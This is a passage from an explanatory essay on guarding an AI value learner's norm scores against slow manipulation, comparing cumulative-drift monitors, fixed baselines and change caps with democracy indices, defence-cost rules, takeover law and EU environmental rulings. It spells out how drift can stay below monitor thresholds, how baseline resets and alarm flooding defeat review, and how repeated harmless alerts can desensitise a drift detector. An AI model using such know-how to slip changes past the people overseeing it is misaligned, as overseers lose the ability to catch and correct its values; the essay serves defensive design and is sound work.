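In the version that Tunga and colleagues describe, the sum goes back to zero after an alarm. If reviewers look at a 9-point rise, find nothing wrong and restart the monitor, the next alarm will come after another 9 points. Four such reviews would cover a rise from 30 to 66, but a reviewer who saw only the change since the last alarm would never see more than a quarter of it. The monitor therefore needs a second check that compares the present norm with a stored past state.

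### A monitor of slow democratic decline

Political scientists already use a rule of this kind to find countries where democratic norms and institutions are wearing away. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, scores countries every year on an Electoral Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. A companion dataset, Episodes of Regime Transformation, picks out periods of lasting change in either direction. Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, set out the default rule. For a decline, it works like this:

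1. A possible episode opens when the index falls by at least 0.01 in a year.
2. The episode counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10.
3. It can survive up to five years without another fall of 0.01. Edgell and colleagues chose five years because that is a typical electoral cycle.
4. It ends if the index recovers by 0.03 in one year, or by 0.10 over the five-year window.

In *Episodes of regime transformation*, Maerz, Edgell and colleagues adjusted the thresholds against the histories of real countries rather than deriving them from a theory of how democracies fail. They tried to catch meaningful change from its start without letting episodes overlap. Under the resulting rule, there were 680 episodes between 1900 and 2019, including 253 declines.

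Turkey is one of their main illustrations. A dataset that sorts countries into democracies and autocracies can record only the year a country crosses the line, which for Turkey was 2014. The episode rule dates the decline from 2007, so it includes the earlier pressure on journalists and civil society. The earlier date could matter a good deal, because few democracies recover once an episode is under way. Of the 84 declines that began in democracies and had a known outcome by 2019, 65 ended in democratic breakdown. But the episode dataset includes only declines that had already reached 0.10, so this figure doesn't show how often a small early fall leads to a breakdown.

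The rule is also better at dating a decline afterwards than at giving early warning. A country that loses 0.01 a year doesn't reach a total of 0.10 until the tenth year. The dataset counts the episode only then, and backdates its start by a decade.

A decline can also be too slow for the rule to find at all. Suppose a country's index falls by 0.009 every year for twenty years, from 0.80 to 0.62. The total loss of 0.18 is nearly twice what an episode needs to count, but no episode opens because no single year's fall reaches 0.01. The V-Dem Institute's program for applying the rule, *R/get_eps.R*, checks the total only for sequences that the yearly test has already opened. A country that lost 0.01 a year for ten years would count, although its total loss would be only 0.10.

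V-Dem's yearly threshold is similar to CUSUM's allowance, since both set a speed below which a decline doesn't register. Once a decline is under way, CUSUM still subtracts the allowance every period, while V-Dem's rule counts smaller falls in full as long as a fall of 0.01 occurs often enough to keep the episode open.

Almost no real country would decline as evenly as the one in the example, and a change of 0.009 in one year is usually too small to distinguish from measurement error. That is a reason to add changes up over longer periods. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues compared changes in V-Dem's data over one, five and ten years. A recent global trend was hard to see in the yearly changes, but many more countries showed a clear decline over ten years.

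The V-Dem software also allows researchers to vary the thresholds. Pelke and Croissant (2021), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Autocratization Episodes*, compared 26 ways of identifying declines since 1900 and found major inconsistencies between them. They favour V-Dem's threshold, a total decline of 10 percent of the scale, but advise researchers to check their findings against others. A developer who monitored norm scores could similarly run a fast and a slow monitor side by side.

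The rule is still in use. Version 16 of the V-Dem Institute's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)* software works with the latest edition of the data. The institute reports that nearly a quarter of the world's countries were in decline in 2025, with Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States among the new cases.

### Whether the experts' standards have moved

A monitor that adds up small changes depends on accurate readings. V-Dem's index relies partly on experts who judge matters such as how free a country's media are. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have suggested that these experts, surrounded by news of democracy in trouble, may have started to rate countries more harshly. On measures that need less judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, Little and Meng found little sign of a global decline in recent years. If the experts' standards did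 shift, part of the decline in the index reflects that shift rather than changes in the countries.

Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied that the project has several defences against this. Experts answer narrow questions on scales with written definitions, rather than rating "democracy" as such, and a statistical model gives less weight to an expert who keeps diverging from the others. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably couldn't correct for the change if all the experts on a country became stricter together.

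They therefore looked for traces that such a shift would leave:

- A general gloom should lower scores almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, however, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved and more than 100 did neither.
- Experts who had become stricter might be expected to go back and lower their own earlier ratings. From 2019 onwards, fewer than 1.4 percent of them changed their scores on any of the questions examined, and the changes didn't lean towards pessimism.
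- A shared bias should make countries' scores move together more than they used to. If anything, yearly changes have become less alike.

The first and third tests are fairly good evidence against a bias that affects every country equally. They are weaker evidence against a bias that mainly affects doubtful cases, where experts have more room for interpretation. The second test may miss the most worrying kind of shift, because experts who don't notice that their standards have changed have no reason to revise old answers.

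Knutsen and colleagues offer another explanation for why the two kinds of measure disagree. Modern leaders who undermine democracy tend to avoid blatant acts such as stuffing ballot boxes, so measures that count such acts may have become worse at detecting decline. The disagreement alone doesn't show which kind of measure has drifted. Little and Meng say in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they wanted to provoke a debate about measurement, not to give a final answer about the trend.

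A later experiment tested part of the objection. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those working for the project in 2024. Of these, 88 percent thought that democracy had declined around the world in the past decade. To bring the global trend to mind, the researchers asked about half of the experts about it first, and then about the country they knew best. The other half answered in the opposite order.

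On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), experts who had just thought about the world rated their own country's democratic trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others. The difference could easily be chance. But thinking about the world did lower their ratings of the quality of their country's restaurants, from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues take this to suggest that experts can keep their general mood out of judgments in their own field.

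The result suggests that passing moods have little effect on the answers, but the experiment changed only the order of a few questions. Ten years of alarming headlines might have an effect even if a single reminder doesn't. The estimate is also imprecise enough to be compatible with a drop of up to 0.11. Most of the researchers work or have worked on V-Dem, though they registered their main analyses in advance and Little and Meng commented on the design.

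How much the dispute matters for a value learner depends on what its scores measure. If a norm score is the share of people who accept a practice, it should record a shift in people's standards. The problem arises if a developer pays a panel of raters to judge how intrusive various workplace practices are. Raters who see such cases every day may get used to them and start rating the same practices as less intrusive. The suspected error in the V-Dem dispute was that experts reported a decline that hadn't happened. Raters like these would instead hide a real decline, and no choice of *k* and *h* can correct that.

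V-Dem has a partial remedy that a developer could copy. Since 2020 it has asked new experts who rate recent years to also rate selected dates going back to 1900, so that they judge the present against a longer past. A panel of raters could score a few old cases with the new ones each quarter. If the scores for the old cases changed, the developer would know that the panel's standards had changed.

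### Slow drift in simulated robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested which drifts a monitor misses in a more controlled setting, using four simulated robots: a running "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and an "ant". Each had a controller, trained by trial and error, and a separate model that predicted the robot's next sensor readings. Unusually large prediction errors would suggest that something was wrong. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the velocity readings and increased it at a constant rate for the remaining 700 steps.

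Hong tested three families of detector. The first compared a smoothed average of the prediction errors with their normal level, the second measured how much the errors varied, and the third checked whether individual errors were larger than nearly all the errors from before the drift.

Every detector's detection rate rose from almost 0 to almost 100 percent within a narrow range of drift speeds. The detectors classified slower drift as normal variation. This threshold speed depended on the settings, and within the first family of detectors it varied by a factor of about ten between the most and least sensitive versions. Making the prediction model larger and more accurate barely changed the threshold.

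The threshold was also hard to predict for a new robot. The hopper's model made the smallest errors of the four, yet the detectors caught drift in the hopper only when it was faster than the drift they could catch in the other robots. For any one robot, Hong could estimate the threshold fairly well from the detector's settings, but a single formula for all four worked poorly. In the walker, some detectors raised alarms in up to 44 percent of runs with almost no drift.

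Hong also tried an error that swung back and forth around zero, and no detector caught it at any strength. Hong explains that the upward and downward errors cancel out, so nothing builds up, and notes that the strongest swings were well above the normal noise. However, the comparison with steady drift doesn't isolate the effect of the error's shape, because the two errors also differed greatly in size. At a strength of 0.01, the steady error grew to 7 units by the end of a run, while the swinging error never exceeded 0.01.

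The hopper often fell before any detector detected the drift. At one moderate speed of drift, it fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, while the detector needed about 50 steps of data. No detector fired at that speed. The hopper is unstable and falls in about half of its runs even with almost no drift. The walker showed the same problem only mildly, and the other two robots didn't show it.

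CUSUM raised false alarms more than 95 percent of the time when there was no drift. This happened because CUSUM assumes a steady background, and the prediction errors wandered even when nothing was wrong. Hong concludes that it is unsuited to this kind of signal. But detectors that add up changes had an advantage in the gradual-drift test of OOD-RL-Bench, so the method's value seems to depend heavily on how steady the signal is and how well the detector is tuned to it.

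That warning applies to norms. The false-alarm figures in the table above assume that opinion stays still when nobody is pushing it. If opinion moves several points over a few years on its own, the true figures will be worse, and a developer could find out how much worse only by running the monitor on old survey data. Hong's difficulty in predicting one robot's threshold from another's also suggests that a developer should tune the monitor separately for each type of practice. For example, opinion on office dress may change much more than opinion on theft.

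Other parts of the study apply less well to norms. The robots' sensors gave wrong readings while the world stayed the same, but a norm score can move because people really have changed their minds. Each run lasted only 1,000 steps, so a slow drift that went undetected might have shown up in a longer run. A campaign to shift norms could last for decades, but the monitoring could continue for just as long. Swings around zero are also less of a concern for norms, because a score that keeps returning to 30 has not shifted overall.

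Failure before detection has only a loose counterpart here, since a society doesn't fail outright after 25 steps. But in the nine quarters before the alarm in the worked example, the system would have become steadily more willing to help employers read staff messages, and some employees might have lost their jobs because of what their managers found. An alarm can lead reviewers to restore the old norm, but that wouldn't undo these earlier effects.

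### The largest change that raises no alarm

Testing a monitor against a particular campaign shows only how well it detects that campaign. Engineers who protect industrial plants from falsified sensor readings often calculate the largest deviation that anyone could cause without setting off an alarm, so they don't have to guess what an attacker will do.

Tunga and colleagues use this measure to compare detectors, with a simulated chemical reactor as their example. A detector that judges each reading separately leaves an attacker more room than CUSUM does, because CUSUM's allowance is normally smaller than the threshold for a single reading. They also examine a detector between these two, which adds up only the most recent readings. If it covers a single reading, it is the same as the first detector, and it becomes more like CUSUM as it covers more readings.

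For the norm monitor, the calculation is short. At any moment, the running sum is at least as large as the total rise since any earlier quarter, minus *k* for each quarter in between. As long as there has been no alarm, the sum is at most *h*. Over *n* quarters without an alarm, therefore:

rise in the measured score ≤ *h* + *k* × *n*

With *h* at 4 and *k* at 0.5, the limit over ten years is 4 + 0.5 × 40, or 24 points. It applies to every path, whether the score climbs steadily, moves in bursts or repeatedly reverses direction. Without the monitor, the score could climb from 30 to the top of the scale in about six years.

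A developer could publish this figure in plain terms: "No norm can rise by more than 24 points in ten years without an alarm." People who know nothing about CUSUM could then argue about whether 24 points is too many. They might well think so, since a rise from 30 to 54 percent turns a minority view into a majority one. It would also be easier to compare two developers' systems by this figure than by their thresholds, which may work in different ways.

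Publishing the figure might help a campaigner, because it shows how much change is possible. It doesn't reveal the settings behind it, since many combinations of *k* and *h* give 24. The figure is also a worst case, which already assumes an opponent who knows the system well. If a developer would be embarrassed to publish it, the monitor probably should be improved.

The figure limits only the change in the measured score. With polls of 1,000 people, the change in true opinion could easily differ from that by up to 4 points in either direction. The figure also assumes that people act on every alarm. Tunga and colleagues warn that if an attack can set off alarms as often as false ones normally occur, the possible deviation has no limit unless the operator adds other checks. A monitor therefore gives a developer no real guarantee if it raises so many false alarms that staff routinely dismiss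 them. The false-alarm rate and the share of alarms that somebody properly investigates should be published with the figure.

The allowance matters most in this formula because it is added every quarter, while the alarm level is added only once. Over ten years, *k* contributes 20 of the 24 points and *h* the other 4. Over twenty years the limit rises to 44 points, enough to take the norm from 30 to 74. A developer who wanted to allow no more than 10 points in ten years could set *h* at 6 and *k* at 0.1, but reviewers would eventually have to examine every norm that kept rising by more than 0.4 points a year. Even with those settings, the limit would keep growing by 4 points every decade.

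## Comparing present norms with a fixed past state

A cumulative-drift monitor lets a norm move further the longer a campaign lasts, because its allowance excuses a little movement every quarter. A *fixed baseline*, a recorded past state of norms that updates do not alter, has no such allowance. The developer stores a dated record of every norm score, and the system sends a norm to human reviewers once its latest score stands a set distance from the record. If *b* is the recorded score, *s* the latest score and *D* the limit, review begins when:

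|*s* − *b*| ≥ *D*

Suppose the recorded acceptance of reading staff messages is 30 and the limit is 10 points. If acceptance rises by 1 point a quarter, the alarm goes off in quarter 10. If it rises by half a point a quarter, which a CUSUM monitor with an allowance of 0.5 never detects, the alarm goes off in quarter 20. Steady drift of *v* points a quarter reaches a limit of *D* points in *D*/*v* quarters, so slower drift delays the alarm but doesn't prevent it.

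Polling error causes few false alarms when the limit is this wide. If acceptance stays at 30 percent and both scores come from polls of 1,000 people, chance alone will put them 10 points apart about once in a million comparisons. A system that tracked 2,000 practices in 50 countries would produce one such alarm every two or three years.

Innocent change can also move many norms far from their recorded past state. Suppose each norm moves randomly by about 1 point a quarter. After ten years, roughly one norm in nine would be at least 10 points from its recorded value, and after 25 years roughly one in three. Reviewers would have to examine thousands of norms that no campaign had influenced.

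### Which date to store

A campaign may have started before the launch date, which is the obvious choice for the baseline. If the employers' association has already raised acceptance from 22 to 30, the baseline recorded at launch will be 30. Older polls can help where they exist.

A single poll is also a weak baseline, because its error affects every later comparison. If the launch poll reads 27 when true acceptance is 30, the alarm will always go off 3 points too early for a rise and 3 points too late for a fall. Averaging four quarterly surveys would reduce this error and dilute the effect of a scandal in any one quarter.

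A developer can also compare each score with the scores from several past dates at once. The table shows when three such tests would trigger if acceptance was flat before launch and rose steadily afterward.

| Rise (points a quarter) | One year ago, limit 5 | Five years ago, limit 10 | Launch, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
| 1 | Never | Quarter 10 | Quarter 15 |
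| 0.5 | Never | Quarter 20 | Quarter 30 |
| 0.25 | Never | Never | Quarter 60 |

Comparisons with the recent dates warn of fast change earlier, but those dates move forward every quarter, so sufficiently slow drift never triggers an alarm. Only the launch record stays fixed. The one-year test is also the noisiest. With polls of 1,000 people, it would produce about 1,500 false alarms a quarter across 100,000 norms.

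### How resets bring the moving baseline back

Resetting the record after each review has the same drawback as restarting a CUSUM monitor after each alarm. If reviewers approve the rise to 40 and make 40 the new record, the baseline moves again, in steps of 10 points instead of 3.

The US government has had this problem with weapons costs. The Nunn-McCurdy Act requires the Pentagon to report to Congress when a programme's cost per unit grows too much. According to the US Department of Defense, the threshold was once 15 percent above the current baseline estimate, and programmes could avoid a breach by resetting their baseline shortly before they reached the threshold. A programme that reset its baseline after every 14 percent rise could nearly double its unit cost in five rounds without a breach.

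Congress responded by adding a comparison with the original estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* explains that a significant breach now occurs at 15 percent over the current estimate or 30 percent over the original one. A critical breach occurs at 25 or 50 percent, respectively. The programme with repeated 14 percent rises would now breach the 30 percent limit during the third rise.

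The US Code also restricts changes to the original estimate. A revision counts as the new original only if the secretary of the military department concerned determines that costs have passed the critical threshold. The Secretary of Defense must then include the change in the next report to Congress.

But when Congress introduced the new comparison, it let programmes already more than 50 percent over their original estimates treat the current estimate as the original. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reported that the F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk drone had both passed that level, yet neither counted as a breach under the new comparison. A note in the US Code still requires reports on these programmes to show the first estimate "without adjustment or revision".

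A value learner's developer could do the same. After approving a norm at 40, reviewers could measure later changes from 40 so that the alarm doesn't sound every quarter, while the system permanently keeps the launch score of 30. If the score then reached 50, the next reviewers would see that it had risen 20 points since launch, and a change that large could require a more senior panel. The staff who handle alarms shouldn't control the launch record, since they could reduce their work by resetting it. Publishing the record on the day it is made would let outsiders check later that nobody has altered it.

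Comparing only with the latest version can mislead even when nobody is trying to manipulate the result. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses AI systems that propose changes to themselves, test them on a sample of questions and keep any change that seems to beat the current version. Suppose the test questions are new in every round and every proposal makes the system 1 point worse, but test noise makes one look like an improvement in a fifth of the rounds. After 50 rounds the system will be about 10 points worse, although every change it accepted appeared to improve it. Testing the latest version against the original on a large new set of questions would reveal the loss.

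### When words change their meaning

A comparison across twenty years also depends on people still understanding the question the same way. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam described *concept creep*, the gradual broadening of ideas about harm, such as abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice. These ideas may expand to include new kinds of case, as when "abuse" came to include emotional neglect, or milder cases of the same kind. Other psychologists have found that people on the political right have similarly broad ideas of matters that concern them, such as terrorism.

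Concept creep can set off a false alarm. Suppose pollsters ask whether employers may "monitor" staff, and at launch everyone takes this to mean reading messages, which 30 percent accept. Twenty years later, half the public still takes it that way, but the other half takes it to mean recording working hours, which 70 percent accept. Measured acceptance rises from 30 to 50 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about either practice.

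Asking the same survey question at two dates can hide a real change in norms, especially when the question contains a moral judgment. If pollsters ask whether employers may "spy on" staff, nearly everyone may say no both times, even though people may have stopped thinking of reading staff messages as spying.

Asking about specific cases reduces both problems. For example, a question might describe a manager reading messages that a warehouse worker sent her sister from a work phone at lunch. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used similar rules to adapt old survey questions for readers in both 1930 and the present. They named the practice in question, left out explicitly moral words and dropped questions that asked about facts. A 1936 question about "the birth control movement", for example, became a sentence about married couples limiting the number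 of their children. Even plain words needed testing, since an AI model trained on old texts took "end a pregnancy" to mean childbirth until the researchers added "deliberately".

Rewording a question makes new answers harder to compare with the old score. Even if the wording stays the same, its meaning can shift. When a developer has to change a question, pollsters could ask half of the sample the old version and the other half the new version for a year. The difference between the two halves' scores would show how much of any jump came from the wording.

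### Storing reasons or a whole model

Survey scores are easy to keep and compare, but they don't show why people held a view, so a record could also include written reasons. If people objected to employers reading messages because most workers had only one phone, reviewers could check whether that was still true. Written reasons can't trigger a numerical alarm, so they work best alongside the scores.

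Neither kind of record can answer a question that nobody asked at the time. A language model that preserved a period's outlook might. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built models for each of the nine centuries from the 13th to the 21st, using 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022. They used the models as stand-ins for people of each period in three tasks:

- *Following*: an AI system receives each century's preferences in turn and has to match them.
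- *Predicting*: the system gets more credit for matching the values of later centuries.
- *Coevolving*: the system's answers also influence the simulated people, and the score depends on whether their values still progress.

The "following" task compared two ways of updating a system. One trained the previous century's version further, while the other went back to the same initial model every time. With direct preference optimisation, both scored about 7 out of 8. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains on a separate model of people's preferences, returning to the initial model scored 4.3 and continuing scored 3.6. In the "predicting" task, continuing did better with the same method, scoring 23.3 out of 45 against 16.8 for returning to the initial model. The researchers call their results exploratory. Returning to the initial model wouldn't stop a salami campaign anyway,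 because the system would still learn the latest preferences without measuring how far they have moved.

The historical models in *ProgressGym* would make poor baselines. The researchers adapted them from Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and used another modern model to clean the historical documents and translate old English into current English. One model per century is also far too coarse for a ten-year campaign, and the researchers concede that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Asked about God and the King, the 13th-century model calls God the ultimate ruler, but then describes what happens "in many monarchies", much as a modern encyclopaedia would.

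Later projects have tried to keep modern knowledge out by training models from scratch. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text published before 1931. The model still learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations because their filter missed some later material. They also used a current Claude model to judge its answers during training, which they say inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, limited the answers used in training to words from historical documents and built a test of their model's knowledge that covers 2,344 events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of Classical Chinese with a knowledge cutoff.

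It is harder to check whether such models represent people's views. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's moral judgments with the oldest available Gallup polls on eight questions and found the same majority view on five. Random guessing would do at least that well more than a third of the time. The polls were also taken after the model's cutoff, and Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to the model doesn't establish what people believed at the time.

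*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on writing from 1831 to 1930. When the models had to write a passage suited to a particular context, the best score was 71.7, compared with an average of 90 for authentic answers. Talkie scored only 32.9, although it did best when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to authentic answers. Modern models wrote better but tended to caricature the past, for instance by making female characters too pious. Published writing also represents elites more than everyone else, so even a perfect model of it would be a biased record of public norms.

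A developer can store today's model as a baseline for future comparisons, which avoids having to reconstruct past norms later. The developer needs to keep the old model itself because, as Yakura and colleagues note, telling a newer one to ignore later knowledge doesn't work reliably. The stored model could answer new questions years later, but its answers would show how the AI system used to judge a case, which may differ from how the public did. The model might also misinterpret practices and words that arose after its training.

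Such a model could influence reviewers more than its accuracy justifies. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 people talked with either talkie or a current model and predicted its moral judgments, in sessions that typically took 22 minutes. Those who used talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. With the current model, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Reviewers should therefore see the original survey answers before they consult a stored model, and give those answers more weight.

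### The Moral Anchor System

*Moral Anchor System* (Ravindran, 2025) describes software for preventing value drift in an AI agent. The software estimates the agent's concern for usefulness, empathy and rules, forecasts how these will change, and alerts a person when its estimate becomes too uncertain. Despite its name, the system does not use a dated record, so it might give no alert if the agent's values change steadily while the uncertainty stays low.

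Ravindran tested the system only on simple learning agents in a five-by-five maze, adding noise to their learned values to simulate drift. In the paper's summary, Ravindran reports 85 percent detection and a false-alarm rate that falls to 8 percent. But the results table shows 64 to 73 percent detection, with false alarms on 55 to 59 percent of normal steps, which would make the system of little use to reviewers.

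The design also raises its alert threshold after a person dismisses three alerts in a row. This is meant to prevent fatigue, but it lets the standard move again. Someone who could provoke harmless alerts might make the system less sensitive before attempting a real change.

### Constitutions that protect a core

Some courts use a fixed reference point to limit how far a constitution can change. India's Supreme Court ruled in *Kesavananda Bharati* on 24 April 1973 that Parliament may amend the constitution but may not destroy its *basic structure*. The ruling raised a question about the Ninth Schedule, a list of laws that the constitution shields from challenges based on fundamental rights. Parliament could add laws to the list by amendment, and the list grew from 13 laws in 1951 to 284.

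The court took up the question in *I.R. Coelho* in 2007. Chief Justice Sabharwal explains in the judgment that the 1973 date matters because the court announced the doctrine that day. Ambwani (2007) recounts in *The 9th Schedule Case* that nine judges unanimously held that courts may review laws added to the list after *Kesavananda Bharati* if they destroy or damage the basic structure. Under the ruling, courts measure a long series of additions against the same core. But the court did not find that many harmless amendments had together destroyed that core.

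Colombia offers a closer parallel, though with only two steps. In 2005 its Constitutional Court accepted an amendment that let a president serve a second consecutive term. In 2010 the court blocked a referendum on allowing a third, partly because twelve years in office would upset the balance between the president and the institutions meant to check presidential power. The second step would have added the same number of years as the first, but the court considered their combined effect.

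These courts can strike down a change, while an alarm from a fixed baseline only starts a review. Judges work from principles, so they can notice damage that doesn't show up in a number, but they have to agree on what the core contains. A developer could borrow the idea of a core by setting a limit of 5 points for a few important norms, such as those against cruelty, and a wider limit for the rest.

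### Whether a record gives the past too much power

The main objection to a fixed baseline is that it gives past opinion authority over the present. People in the past were wrong about many things. For example, comparing present norms with a record made before attitudes to drunk driving changed would have flagged the improvement as a problem. If the system then kept giving the old advice, it could help preserve the error.

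Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study how AI might make false beliefs permanent. In their mathematical model, an AI system learns from its users' beliefs and the users learn from its advice. They treat the advice as independent evidence, although part of it is their own opinion coming back to them, so they count the same evidence twice. Let *N* be the number of users plus the AI system, λ₁ the system's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the system. The group is certain to miss the truth if:

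(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, it is enough for both levels of trust to exceed 0.1, where 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own.

The real-world evidence is mixed. In a year of conversations with ChatGPT models, the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages became less diverse over time with GPT-4 but more diverse with GPT-3.5. In the main analysis, diversity also turned downwards when new versions arrived. Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because other changes over time could have contributed.

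Their model has no stored record, so applying it to fixed baselines extends their argument. A record that users' answers cannot alter is outside the feedback loop, so it could show that the loop had moved opinion a long way. But the loop can also lock in a mistaken norm by keeping it exactly where it was, and comparison with the record would not detect that.

The best reply to the objection is that the record only triggers a review, and reviewers may approve a change of any size. The distance between present norms and the record doesn't show whether a flagged change is good. A defender could add that having no record isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever most recently shifted opinion.

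This reply depends on reviewers reaching decisions. The old norm stays in force while they deliberate, so a backlog of several years would amount to a veto. A deadline helps only if the developer chooses carefully what happens when reviewers miss it. If the system then adopts the change, a campaigner could try to overwhelm reviewers with alarms so that they miss the deadline, while if it refuses the change, delay still protects the old norm. Publishing how many flagged norms are waiting, and for how long, would at least let outsiders see whether the record had become a veto.

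## Limits on total change per period

A fixed baseline has no effect until a norm has moved a long way, and until then the employers' association can raise the held norm by up to 3 points a quarter. A *change cap* limits how far a held norm may move within a set period unless reviewers approve more. If the cap is *C* points a year, moving the held norm by *D* points without review takes at least *D*/*C* years. The association could raise the norm for reading staff messages from 30 to 60 in about two and a half years without a cap, but would need at least 15 years with a cap of 2 points a year.

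In the steady campaign described earlier, opinion rose by 1 point a quarter, which moved the held norm from 30 to 69 in ten years. A cap of 2 points a year would limit the rise to 20 points, about half as much.

### How the cap exposes a faster campaign

Suppose the system applies the cap as a limit of half a point per quarter. It still compares the confirmed level of opinion with the held norm and calls in reviewers if the two differ by more than 3 points. Otherwise, it moves the held norm towards the confirmed level by no more than half a point.

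A rise of 1 point a quarter never leads to a review without the cap. The cap limits the held norm's rise to 2 points a year while opinion rises by 4, so the gap between them grows by 2 points a year. In quarter 7, the confirmed level is 36 and the held norm is 32.5. The gap has passed 3 points, so reviewers have to decide.

If opinion rises by *v* points a year, the gap passes a 3-point threshold after about 3/(*v* − *C*) years. The table gives the exact quarter when this happens for steady rises, ignoring polling error.

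| Rise in opinion (points a year) | Reviewers called in | Held norm at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Quarter 3 | 30.5 |
| 4 | Quarter 7 | 32.5 |
| 3 | Quarter 12 | 35 |
| 2.5 | Quarter 22 | 40 |
| 2 | Never | About 50 after ten years |

The cap never exposes a campaign that stays at or below it, so the fastest steady drift that can escape review falls from 12 points a year to 2.

The arithmetic is the same as for the CUSUM monitor, with the cap in place of the allowance. The main difference is that a capped norm moves less while the sum builds up. By quarter 7 it has risen 2.5 points, compared with 5 for an uncapped norm.

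Calling in reviewers doesn't stop the campaign. If they approve the 3.5-point change, the gap starts again from zero, as CUSUM's sum does after an alarm. Reviewers would get six such cases in ten years, and if they approved all six, the held norm would end at 67.5, almost as high as without a cap.

### Australia's 3 percent creep rule

Australian takeover law has a cap of this kind. An investor normally can't go above 20 percent of the votes in a listed company without making a takeover bid, getting the other shareholders' approval or using another permitted route. One such route, which the Australian Securities and Investments Commission calls the "3% creep exception" in *Regulatory Guide 6* (2026), allows slow purchases. A person who has had at least 19 percent of the votes throughout the past six months may buy more, as long as the new total is no more than 3 percentage points above the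 total six months earlier.

The limit on share purchases was originally meant to restrict how fast anyone could gain control without a formal bid, so that the people affected had time to make informed decisions. Those decisions also require disclosure, so large shareholders must tell the stock exchange within two business days whenever their voting power changes by 1 percentage point or more, and ASIC may challenge purchases by someone who has failed to disclose a stake. A capped value learner would need something similar, such as a public notice each time a held norm has moved by a point. Otherwise the cap might only slow a change enough for people to get used to it, as they do with unusual weather.

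The rule limits the pace but not the total. An investor with 20 percent could reach 50 percent in about five years.

*Evaluating Creeping Acquisitions* (da Silva Rosa, Kingsbury and Yermack, 2015) reviews about 50,000 shareholding notices from April 2003 to April 2013 to see how investors used the rule. It identifies 242 creeping acquisitions, compared with 607 successful takeovers and similar schemes. The median gain was 3 percentage points. The largest was 19.8 points in about three and a half years, close to the fastest pace the rule allows. In the best-known case, the billionaire James Packer raised his stake in the casino company Crown from 37 percent in 2009 to 50 percent in 2012.

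Most investors stayed well below the cap. The median pace was about 1.5 points every six months, half of what the law permits, and investors who bought repeatedly were no faster. Da Silva Rosa and colleagues think the investors were probably being tactical, because buying at full speed might alert others and push up the price. Some may not have wanted control. The data probably also miss some of the slowest buyers, since the researchers left out acquisitions made mainly in steps of less than 1 point.

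Few investors needed a majority, either. Half of them stopped below 28 percent, and many repeat buyers stopped at around 25 percent, which is enough to block the most important shareholder resolutions. A norm score may have similar thresholds, where a small movement matters a lot. If an AI system helped employers read messages only once the held norm reached 40, the association would need to move it only 10 points.

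Da Silva Rosa and colleagues saw no pressing reason to change the rule. Britain had already abandoned its own version in 1998, after a dispute over how Emerson Electric had used it to take control of the company Astec. That version allowed 1 percentage point a year above a 30 percent threshold, so even a cap that allows only very slow change can lose support if people dislike the result.

### Environmental rules against splitting projects

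European environmental law instead counts small actions together. A 1985 directive requires an assessment before work begins on any project likely to have significant effects on the environment. Ireland exempted projects below certain sizes, including peat extraction on less than 50 hectares. The European Court of Justice ruled this unlawful in *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999), partly because Ireland had done nothing to stop developers from splitting projects to stay below the limits. Ireland didn't dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed, although machines had turned small-scale cutting into an industry.

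Ireland's forestry rule added up small steps by requiring an assessment once an applicant's new planting, plus any adjacent planting by the same applicant in the previous three years, exceeded 70 hectares. But several developers could plant next to one another, each staying below 70 hectares, and together cover a whole bog. A change cap avoids this problem because it limits how far the norm moves, whoever moves it. Australia's creep rule addresses it by counting the votes of an investor's associates as the investor's own.

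Ireland also objected that nobody had proved any abuse of the thresholds. The court replied that the law's wording was defective, so the European Commission didn't have to wait for harm. By the same reasoning, a developer who can see a weakness in an update filter's rules needn't wait for a campaign to exploit it before fixing them.

*Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a European Commission digest of court rulings, shows that the rule against splitting is now settled law. But in June 2026 the Commission took Ireland back to court over its compliance. According to the European Commission's *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice*, Ireland changed its legislation after the 1999 ruling but has not ensured that all peat cutting is assessed. The main gap is on sites below 50 hectares, the old exemption threshold. The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to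 court over failure to stop illegal peat* (2026) reports that operators without the required permits export 370,000 tonnes of peat a year, worth about €40 million.

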